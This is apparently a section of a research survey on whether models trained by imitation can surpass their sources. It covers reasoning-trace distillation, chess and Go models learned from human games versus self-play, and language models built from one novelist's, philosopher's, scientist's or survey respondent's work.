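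### From copied answers to copied reasoning

Distillation provides a different test, because engineers can ask a teacher model for as much written reasoning as they like. In 2023, many developers were training open models on answers from ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported that this made the models better at following instructions and gave them ChatGPT's style, but did not fix their weaknesses in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The people hired to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

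Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller "student" models on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, which writes out long reasoning traces before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), even a student with 1.5 billion weights did better at mathematics than larger models that didn't write out such traces. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a student with 7 billion weights scored 53.2% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 8.1% for an ordinary chat model of the student's size.

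The reasoning traces probably explain much of the improvement, but the two results are not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that copying reasoning transfers ability while copying answers transfers only style. The 2025 students had also been trained better before distillation, and DeepSeek had chosen its examples carefully. DeepSeek also reports that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for small models, probably because a small model rarely gets a reward on hard problems.

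The students also skipped part of their teacher's development. R1 had learned to reason at length partly through reinforcement learning, which involved many failed attempts. The students learned from the traces R1 wrote afterwards.

### Teachers that are too advanced

The strongest teacher does not always produce the strongest student, which suggests that written reasoning is not all that matters. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often learn less from long traces than from short ones, and less from large teachers than from small ones, especially when they know little about the subject. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested this more widely in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) by pairing 11 teachers with 5 students. Every teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained on one teacher's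 solutions at a time. Here are the average scores for six of the teachers and two of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 3 billion weights | Student with 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |
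| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 18.2 | 54.1 |

The smaller student learned most from Qwen-3-8B, though R1 was much better at mathematics. The larger student learned more from R1. Both learned relatively little from GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because it comes from a different family of models and reasons in an unfamiliar way.

Yang and colleagues could largely predict which traces would work for which student. For each token in a trace, they measured its surprise (the negative log of the probability the student gave it) and its rank among the student's predictions. They then divided the total of the ranks by the total surprise, and a lower ratio was better. For example, a token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a surprise of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.9. A token with a probability of 90%, which must rank first, has a ratio of 9.5, and one with a probability of 0.1% that ranks fiftieth has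 a ratio of 7.2. The best traces therefore contained steps that the student was unlikely to produce but still ranked highly. The ratio's correlation with the students' later scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

Another experiment, in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), compared two teachers of the same size, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. The teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but with the terse teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%. Because the teachers were so close in accuracy, the likely cause of this small drop is the steps that the terse one left out.

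However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that small students learn better from short solutions and can get much worse after training on even a few long ones. This is compatible with the benefits of longer solutions if a student needs the steps it can't supply itself but can't follow a long trace full of detours. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing directly whether a trace suits a student, by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest.

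Earlier training also affects how much a model learns from traces. Wang and colleagues trained both of their 8-billion-weight models further on the same 350,000 examples from R1. The model first trained on ordinary text then scored 1.0% on the school competition, and the one first trained on text with added thinking scored 35.2%.

Training on too many traces can harm a student model that is already good. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight model's average score fell from 67.1% to 58.1% after training on 100,000 solutions. Training it instead on 1,000 solutions that exercised its weaker skills, each labelled with the skills used, raised the score to 68.4%.

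Weak teachers can be useful too. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher grades the student's own attempts token by token. A teacher with 1.7 billion weights produced a better student than a more capable teacher with 4 billion. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student during the first stage of training, when the student also learns from ordinary text. So a student isn't always worse than its teacher, though this falls far short of a student producing new work of a higher rank.

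*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can still outweigh the mismatch, largely because such a teacher solves more problems and so provides more training examples. It recommends checking that distillation helps at all and, if it does, preferring the better teacher when the difference between teachers is large.

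### Working recorded from people

The working in these experiments came from search programs and language models, which can produce millions of examples far more cheaply than people can. One established way to use people is process supervision, in which they mark each step of a solution as well as the answer. Gandhi and colleagues note that this has worked better in mathematics than marking answers alone, but requires a very large number of human labels. People also label steps that have already been written, so the labels don't show how an expert would have found those steps.

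Edits, discarded drafts and screen recordings would come closer to an expert's working. To measure what they add, an AI company could train one model on experts' finished files and another on the same files plus the recordings, with the same amount of computing. The second model might not do better, because an expert's recordings include wasted effort and bad habits, and the Countdown networks copied both from their source. DeepSeek also found that models trained on a good model's outputs consistently did better than models trained directly on human data. That may be because a model's traces include more of the steps, or because one model writes more uniformly than many people do.

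### What a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace is itself an output. It contains the steps the model wrote down, but not the network's internal computation between tokens, of which there is a lot. Qin and colleagues' network could search just as well with a step missing from its trace, so it was presumably doing that step internally. A student that copies such a trace has to find its own way to do the missing step, and that way may differ from the original network's, as happened with the network trained on the finished skull.

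A trace also doesn't record how the model learned to produce it. R1's traces contain false starts on particular problems, but not the reinforcement learning that made R1 likely to detect them and go back. Its students did well without going through that reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that a learner can skip much of its teacher's development when the teacher can write out solutions to the problems at hand.

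*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) is weaker evidence about problems that the teacher model can't solve. A strong teacher writes several corrections of a student model's mistakes, and the student trains on the ones whose first steps it could most easily have produced itself. If the teacher fails on a problem, there is no correction to learn from, so the problem is left out of the training set.

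## Games learned from human moves and games learned from scratch

A written record of a chess game contains the moves but almost none of the calculation behind them. A model trained on such records learns from the players' outputs, and anyone can measure how well it plays from the results of its games. The common Elo rating system puts these results on a single scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

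Models trained only on human moves have outplayed the weaker players they learned from, but they fall short of the strongest ones. Programs that practise against themselves have surpassed all human players, and one of them was trained without any human games.

### Outplaying the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on games from the chess website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for the third. The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their input didn't include a board, the rules or the players' ratings. A model that couldn't produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

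Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a free chess engine, set to three strengths. The models with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,500. At that level, the model with the 1,000 ceiling should score more than 90% against the best players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues use the term *transcendence* for a model performing better than every source it learned from. The model with a ceiling of 1,500 played only about as well as its sources. In a shorter account, also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that the idea came from Maia 1, an older program that learned from players rated 1,100 to 1,200 and plays at around 1,500.

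The effect depends on a setting called temperature. A model gives each possible move y a probability p(y), and the temperature τ controls how it chooses among them:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ), summed over all moves y′

At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as its probability suggests. Suppose it gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 0.5, the first move's share rises to 66%, and at τ = 0.1 it is over 99%. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use exp(p(y)/τ) in place of p(y)^(1/τ), but both formulas pick the likeliest move as τ approaches zero.)

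Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the models beat their ceilings only at low temperatures. They also used Stockfish to judge the moves that the model with a ceiling of 1,000 made in positions from 100 games.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played the engine's first choice | Played one of its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
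| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

A gain of about two percentage points can add up over a game, since the model made 38 moves on average. The gain was also uneven, with more than five points in some positions, probably those where a weak player tends to blunder.

### Why a vote can beat every voter

Suppose k players all face the same positions equally often. A model that predicts them perfectly learns the average of their probabilities. If R is the average score that a way of playing earns, then at τ = 1

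R(model) = (1/k) · Σ R(player i) ≤ the best player's R

So plain imitation can't beat the best player in this setting. But at a temperature close to zero, the model always plays the move with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature gives transcendence exactly when that move scores better, on average, than the best player.

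If three players choose independently between two moves, and each picks the right one 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time.

This result depends mostly on the players making their mistakes independently. If all 101 always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like each of them. Voting also makes things worse if each player is usually wrong. If three independent players are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. But chess usually offers more than two moves, so the right one can win with a minority of the votes. For example, 30% of the votes is enough if the other 70% are split evenly among 20 bad moves.

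Zhang and colleagues explain the model that failed to transcend this way. A player rated 1,000 may play like someone rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote removes, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 may not come from random mistakes in the same way. To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The variety fell as the rating ceiling rose, which fits the explanation. However, most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure covers mainly openings and some endgames.

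All three models ended up near 1,500, but there is some evidence that networks of their size, about 50 million weights, can play better. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a newer and larger chess transformer that played 200-game matches against several older models. It finished 363 rating points ahead of the model with a ceiling of 1,500, but only 166 ahead of another network that is the same size as that model and also reads games as plain text. The two smaller networks may differ in more than their data, however.

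### What the vote throws away

Suppose that one player in a hundred finds the winning move in some position, while sixty choose the same worse move. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the winning move a probability of 1% and the worse one 60%. At τ = 1 it plays the worse move 60 times as often, and at τ = 0.5, 3,600 times as often. At the temperature that gave the best results in chess, it would never play the winning move.

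The vote can't separate a brilliant move from a rare blunder when both have a probability of 1%. It helps when ability means avoiding mistakes that most people usually avoid, but does harm when ability means seeing what almost everyone misses. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

A model can sometimes recover the rare move by *conditioning*, or predicting what a particular kind of player would do instead of what players do in general. Suppose the winning move was found by a master who regularly finds such moves. If the records include names or ratings, the model can learn the master's habits, and asking it for the master's move will produce the winning one. The earlier moves of a game can also identify the master. If they are 500 times as likely to come from the master as from one of the other 99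 players, the odds that the master is playing rise from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of about 83%.

This fails if each brilliant move comes from a different ordinary player, because no name or style identifies those moves, though a score would. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that learned from attempts labelled with how well each had gone. Given a target better than any result in its data, it could reach that target.

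The strongest player in a record of games doesn't have to be human, either. The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of chess engines, whose games are all over the internet. A language model that predicted those games well would have to be able to play superhuman chess, and a user could get it to play that way by telling it that two engines are playing.

### Three routes past the experts

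Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways for a model to outdo its sources. One is voting, which they call *denoising*. In *selection*, the model answers each question the way the people who know the subject would. In *generalisation*, it combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could.

To test these, they built a large web of facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could already have been trained on them. They then simulated experts, each with a copy of the web in which some facts were replaced by false ones. Each expert wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about its copy. The researchers trained a language model on all the experts' paragraphs and had it complete sentences about the true facts.

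In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made different errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts' false answers were scattered, so the true answer was usually the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

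People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a vote preserves those. Selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this route requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a|x) is the share of the writing on x that comes from a, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, experts who know more about a question should tend to write more about it.

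For example, a physicist and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of questions from both fields, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), even at a temperature of 1. If they write equal amounts about both fields, the model is right only 60% of the time. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who kept to their subjects, the model's answers were nearly perfect. The answers became less accurate as the experts wrote more about other subjects.

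Generalisation was harder. The test questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where someone was born, and no single expert knew both facts. The model could recall almost all the individual facts. Guessing from which names often occur together would give 20% accuracy. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that each fell within one expert's knowledge, the model reached 34%, and varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

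Each route benefited from a different kind of diversity: scattered errors for denoising, separate specialities for selection, and varied wording and combinations for generalisation. All the correct answers followed from facts that someone had already recorded. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", which is closer to how Feynman developed his formulation.

### Strong players are harder to copy

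If conditioning on a strong player were enough, a copy of a top grandmaster should play much better than a model of ordinary club players. Badanin tested this with CHSM8. The base model had learned from about a billion games by players rated at least 1,800, followed by 26 million games from stronger players. It reached 1,890 on Stockfish's scale, which isn't directly comparable to human ratings. Badanin then further trained 14 copies, each on the games of one top player, past or present.

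Thirteen of the copies predicted their player's moves better than the base model did, by up to 3.2 percentage points, but they didn't play noticeably better chess. All stayed within 40 rating points of the base model, and the copy of Hikaru Nakamura, which had come to resemble its player most, lost the most strength. The copies picked up the players' habits but not their strength, though more data might help, since each player had left only thousands of games.

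Models trained to imitate ordinary players follow a similar pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Maia chess models, each trained on the games of players in a narrow band of ratings. The models of the weakest players play better than those players do. As the players get stronger, their models improve much less than they do, and the model of players rated in the 1,900s falls hundreds of points short of them. The exception is very fast chess, where people have little time to calculate. In Go, networks trained on masters' games had not got past the middle of the expert range on online servers.

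Networks trained on human moves probably fall short because the moves don't show the calculation behind them. A strong player looks several moves ahead before choosing, and a network trained to predict the choice has to guess the result of that calculation in a single pass.

Jacob and colleagues gave the networks a way to calculate. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many short simulations of how the game might continue. At each point, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

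Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is the probability that the human-trained network gives it. N is the number of simulations that have reached this position, n is the number of those that then tried this move, and c sets how much weight P gets. This search can find the rare winning move from the earlier example. If it starts out rating all moves equally, it will try a move with a P of 1% after roughly 100 simulations. If the move wins, its Q rises and the search returns to it.

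Searching with only 50 simulations per move made the networks both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated in the 1,900s and from 51.1% to 51.3% for those in the 1,100s, as one would expect if stronger players calculate more. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some versions beat the plain network in more than 90% of games while still predicting human moves better. When c was too low, the search drifted away from human play and predicted it less accurately than the plain network did.

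Search therefore made up for some of the reasoning missing from the record of human moves. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their programs against people, so they didn't show that search makes up for all of it.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was first trained to imitate expert human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online server. It predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of the network play against older versions of itself and adjusted it by reinforcement learning. The adjusted copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

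The finished program used both kinds of learning. A network trained on 30 million self-play positions estimated who was winning. But the human-trained network worked better than its stronger copy for suggesting moves to the search. The researchers presume that this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on one. A vote removes these differences between players, but they are useful to a program that can check each suggestion.

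Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network of random weights that knew only the rules. For every move, the network guided a search of 1,600 simulations, which produced better move probabilities, π, than the network's own, p. At the end of the game, the result z was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then lowered

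(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over moves a

where v is the network's prediction of the result. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The second part is the same log loss that trains a language model to predict text. AlphaGo Zero was therefore still imitating, but it imitated its own search. A better network improved the search, which gave the network something better to imitate.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A second, larger version trained for 40 days. These are the ratings from a tournament among the programs:

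| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but was also trained on human games and given hand-designed inputs. It lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. This shows that human games weren't necessary, but it doesn't show that they did harm, since the programs also differed in other ways.

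A cleaner comparison used two networks of the same design, one trained to predict expert moves and the other trained through self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Among AlphaGo's human-trained networks, small gains in move prediction had accompanied large gains in playing strength. Better prediction can therefore make an imitator stronger, but it doesn't reliably show which of two differently trained systems plays better.

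AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are long capturing sequences, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training. At least in Go, then, a system can match and surpass human knowledge through a very different developmental history. That history was still long, since a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games.

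*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the same approach also worked in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with no knowledge beyond the rules.

### Learning from an engine's verdicts

A network can play chess very well without searching or practising if its training data contain more than human moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine more than 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates and had it play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

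The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Most of the positions in these games were new to it, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. Against other programs it was rated 2,299, while Stockfish, with the same thinking time it had used for the estimates, was rated 2,713. The network should therefore score only about 8% against Stockfish, the program it learned from. It also had a little help from Stockfish, which chose between moves when several were almost certain to win, because the network sometimes switched between plans and failed to win.

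Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to copy Stockfish's best move. These solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks that learned the value of every move. Much of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves and so provides about 30 value estimates but only one best move. Records of human games show which moves people played, but they don't identify the best move or estimate the value of any move.

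Newer systems combine these sources in different ways. Badanin's survey includes MAV, a transformer from 2025 that learned several board games and plays chess at grandmaster level, either with a separate search program or by writing out the search itself. It also mentions a 2025 test in which no general-purpose language model could beat a Maia model of players rated 1,100. That result already looks out of date, since an online leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts one of Google's Gemini 4 models at about 2,240 in November 2026, although from only 13 games. General-purpose models have had many kinds of training, so their improvement doesn't show how much chess they learned from the written record.

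### Why games are an easy case

A program can use the rules of chess or Go to work out exactly what position follows from any move, so it can look ahead as far as its computing time allows without testing anything in the real world. A chemist, by contrast, usually has to mix two new compounds to find out what happens. The board also contains everything the players can see, so a model that learns from game records can't be misled by a missing observation like the doctor's unrecorded rash.

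Games also have indisputable results. AlphaGo Zero could learn to play a corner sequence that no professional played because the test was whether it won. A physicist who disagrees with the majority may have found something or may just be wrong, and it can take years to find out which.

Finally, games are easy for a program to practice. A fast game takes minutes, the opponent is a copy that improves at the same rate, and a bad loss does no damage. Silver and Sutton's hope that agents will learn mostly from experience depends on finding similar conditions in other fields. A phase 3 drug trial can take years and produce one result, about as much feedback as AlphaGo Zero got from a single game.

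## Models built from one person's work

Badanin's copies of chess champions picked up their players' habits but not their strength. Other researchers have made copies of novelists, a philosopher, scientists and thousands of survey respondents. They almost always start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of other people's text. Then they either fine-tune it (train it further) on one person's work or put information about the person in its context window. These models copy style well and opinions fairly well. They are much worse at predicting decisions, and there is hardly any evidence that they can match a person's achievements.

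### A novelist's style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes write excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Both groups worked from the same prompt, with 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage.

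In the first round, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only the prompt. For the second, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work, leaving out the passages used in the test. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. They also saw the author's own passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

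Among the trained writers, the odds ratio for style rose from 0.16 to 8.16 after fine-tuning, and the one for quality rose from 0.13 to 1.87. These figures divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes the change look bigger than it was. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the ratio is (74/26) ÷ (26/74), or about 8.1. As percentages, the results are roughly these:

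| Readers | Judging | Chose AI, prompt only | Chose AI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The two rounds used different sets of authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. But fine-tuning clearly removed many of ChatGPT's habits, such as clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

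The AI excerpts were compared with other imitations, not with the authors' own writing. The models also didn't have to decide what to write about. They were trained on passages paired with summaries, and the test set them the same task of turning a summary into the author's prose. It didn't show whether a model could invent the story or sustain it for 300 pages.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many writers, after learning that they had preferred the AI's work, decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it, which readers in a blind test can't see.

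### A philosopher's answers

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will and evolution. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

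The 25 experts on Dennett's work distinguished his answers from the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have scored 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. The experts would score 51% if they recognised his answer to 39% of the questions and guessed the rest. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

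The researchers don't call this a Turing test. In Turing's test, the judge can ask follow-up questions, which might expose a model that produces the right phrases but can't defend them.

The experiment relied on choosing among five finished answers, so it also can't show whether the model could have originated Dennett's philosophy. The model had trained on his published positions. A careful reader of his books can often guess what he would say about a new question, but that doesn't mean the reader could have written the books. To originate those positions, the model would have had to start from other philosophers' work, find something wrong with it, and work out an alternative worth defending for decades.

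### Simulated survey respondents

Most people, unlike Dennett, don't leave a long public record of their opinions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also took surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's survey answers.

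| Prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study reported a score of 85%, on a scale where people's own consistency counts as 100%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale, based on the new figures. The best simulation scored two-thirds of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

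A copy could in principle predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, so 79.5% isn't strictly the ceiling. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and people give their usual one 88.4% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will then match 79.5% of the time (0.884² + 0.116²), but a model that always gave the usual answer would be right 88.4% of the time.

How the participants talked made little difference. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

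### Right about the group, wrong about the person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and money. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues made a "digital twin" of each person by putting that person's answers in GPT-4.1's context window. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, and compared their responses with their twins'.

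The accuracy score measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, models with only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins were better at telling people apart, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones. Squaring this gives 0.04, so the twins' answers typically accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

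Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one each time. Their digital twins answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one but put the two people in the right order.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's own answers also limits how well any twin can do. This noise can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if people's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.5, a perfect prediction of each person's average answer would correlate at 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single answer. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, and newer models didn't help much.

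A simulation can match a group exactly without any information about its individual members. If 60 out of 100 people would accept a job, a model that picks 60 at random will match the total but, on average, be right about only 52 individuals. A model that predicts everyone will accept is right about 60 individuals but overstates the total by 40. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. That may be accurate enough for a pollster, but the system doesn't model any particular person.

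Park's simulations did much better than Peng's twins at telling people apart, with a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. This may be partly due to a better model. But Park's survey also asked about fairly stable attitudes, close to what participants had already discussed, while many of Peng's studies put people in new situations. Park's own results support the second explanation, because the two-hour interviews about people's lives helped the model predict their opinions but not their choices in games played for real money. When the model predicted how much people would share or trust, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 without them. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

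### A scientist's choice of problem

Which problem to take on and how to approach it are among the most important decisions in new scientific work. For *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), Gu, Liu and colleagues collected papers by 217 AI researchers. They gave models a researcher's papers on earlier topics and asked them to reason about a later topic as that researcher would.

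An AI judge compared the results with the real papers on a five-point scale. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no papers to draw on, 3.62 with the right researcher's papers, and 3.49 with a different researcher's. Three other models also did slightly worse with the right papers than with none. Human raters judged that about half of 100 GPT-5.1 attempts simply imitated the researcher's old work. They thought the model had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases, or 4% when it also had the researcher's papers on the new topic.

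This is evidence against the idea that a list of publications contains a scientist's judgement, but the test has weaknesses. It treats the introductions of papers as a record of how the researchers thought, and Medawar complained that papers misrepresent that thinking. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. Testing a researcher's close colleagues on the same task would provide a useful comparison.

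*MirrorMind* (2025) proposes a simpler test, in which a model is given a scientist's recent papers and has to pick which of ten others the scientist wrote next. As in the Dennett experiment, the right answer is among the options and the model has to recognise it. A model could often succeed by choosing the paper closest in subject to the scientist's most recent one.

A publication list also leaves out the problems a scientist turned down, which an apprentice gets to see. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded some of these judgements by having two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-generated research ideas. A model trained on the first researcher's ratings identified which of two new ideas that person preferred 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a model trained on the second researcher's ratings. For the second researcher's preferences, the model trained on their own ratings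 was correct 80.0% of the time and the other model 74.6%. Most of what the models learned was therefore taste that the two researchers shared, and training on a person's own ratings added only a few percentage points of accuracy.

The team then used these models as the reward for training a small idea generator for each researcher. The first researcher preferred their generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second did in 17 of 30. If each choice were a coin toss, results at least this high would occur about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively, so this is weak evidence that the generators had learned either person's taste. Nobody carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether they would have led to good research.

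*Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) suggests a more modest use, in which a mathematician builds up a profile of their own understanding and gives it to a model when they work together. It warns that a profile can carry a mistake from one problem to the next, so the mathematician has to keep questioning it and using their own judgement.

### Achievement and the size of the record

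None of these experiments tests whether a copy can match the achievements of the person it copies. The chess copies come closest, because their games had results. A similar test for a scientist would need a model built from papers, notebooks and letters up to some date, and a way to compare the model's later work with what the scientist went on to do.

Even if a model built from one person's work succeeded, it would be hard to say how much of the success came from that work. Dennett's books and articles contain about 2 million words. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* puts GPT-3's original training text at hundreds of billions of words. If it was 200 billion, Dennett's works would amount to one word for every 100,000 in that text.

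The novelists' records were about the same size. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost at $25 to $276 per author, assuming a price of $25 per million tokens for fine-tuning and $3 for generating text. This implies roughly 1 to 11 million tokens per author, with a median of about 3 million. If a model had first been trained on ten trillion tokens, the median author's work would add about one token for every 3 million.

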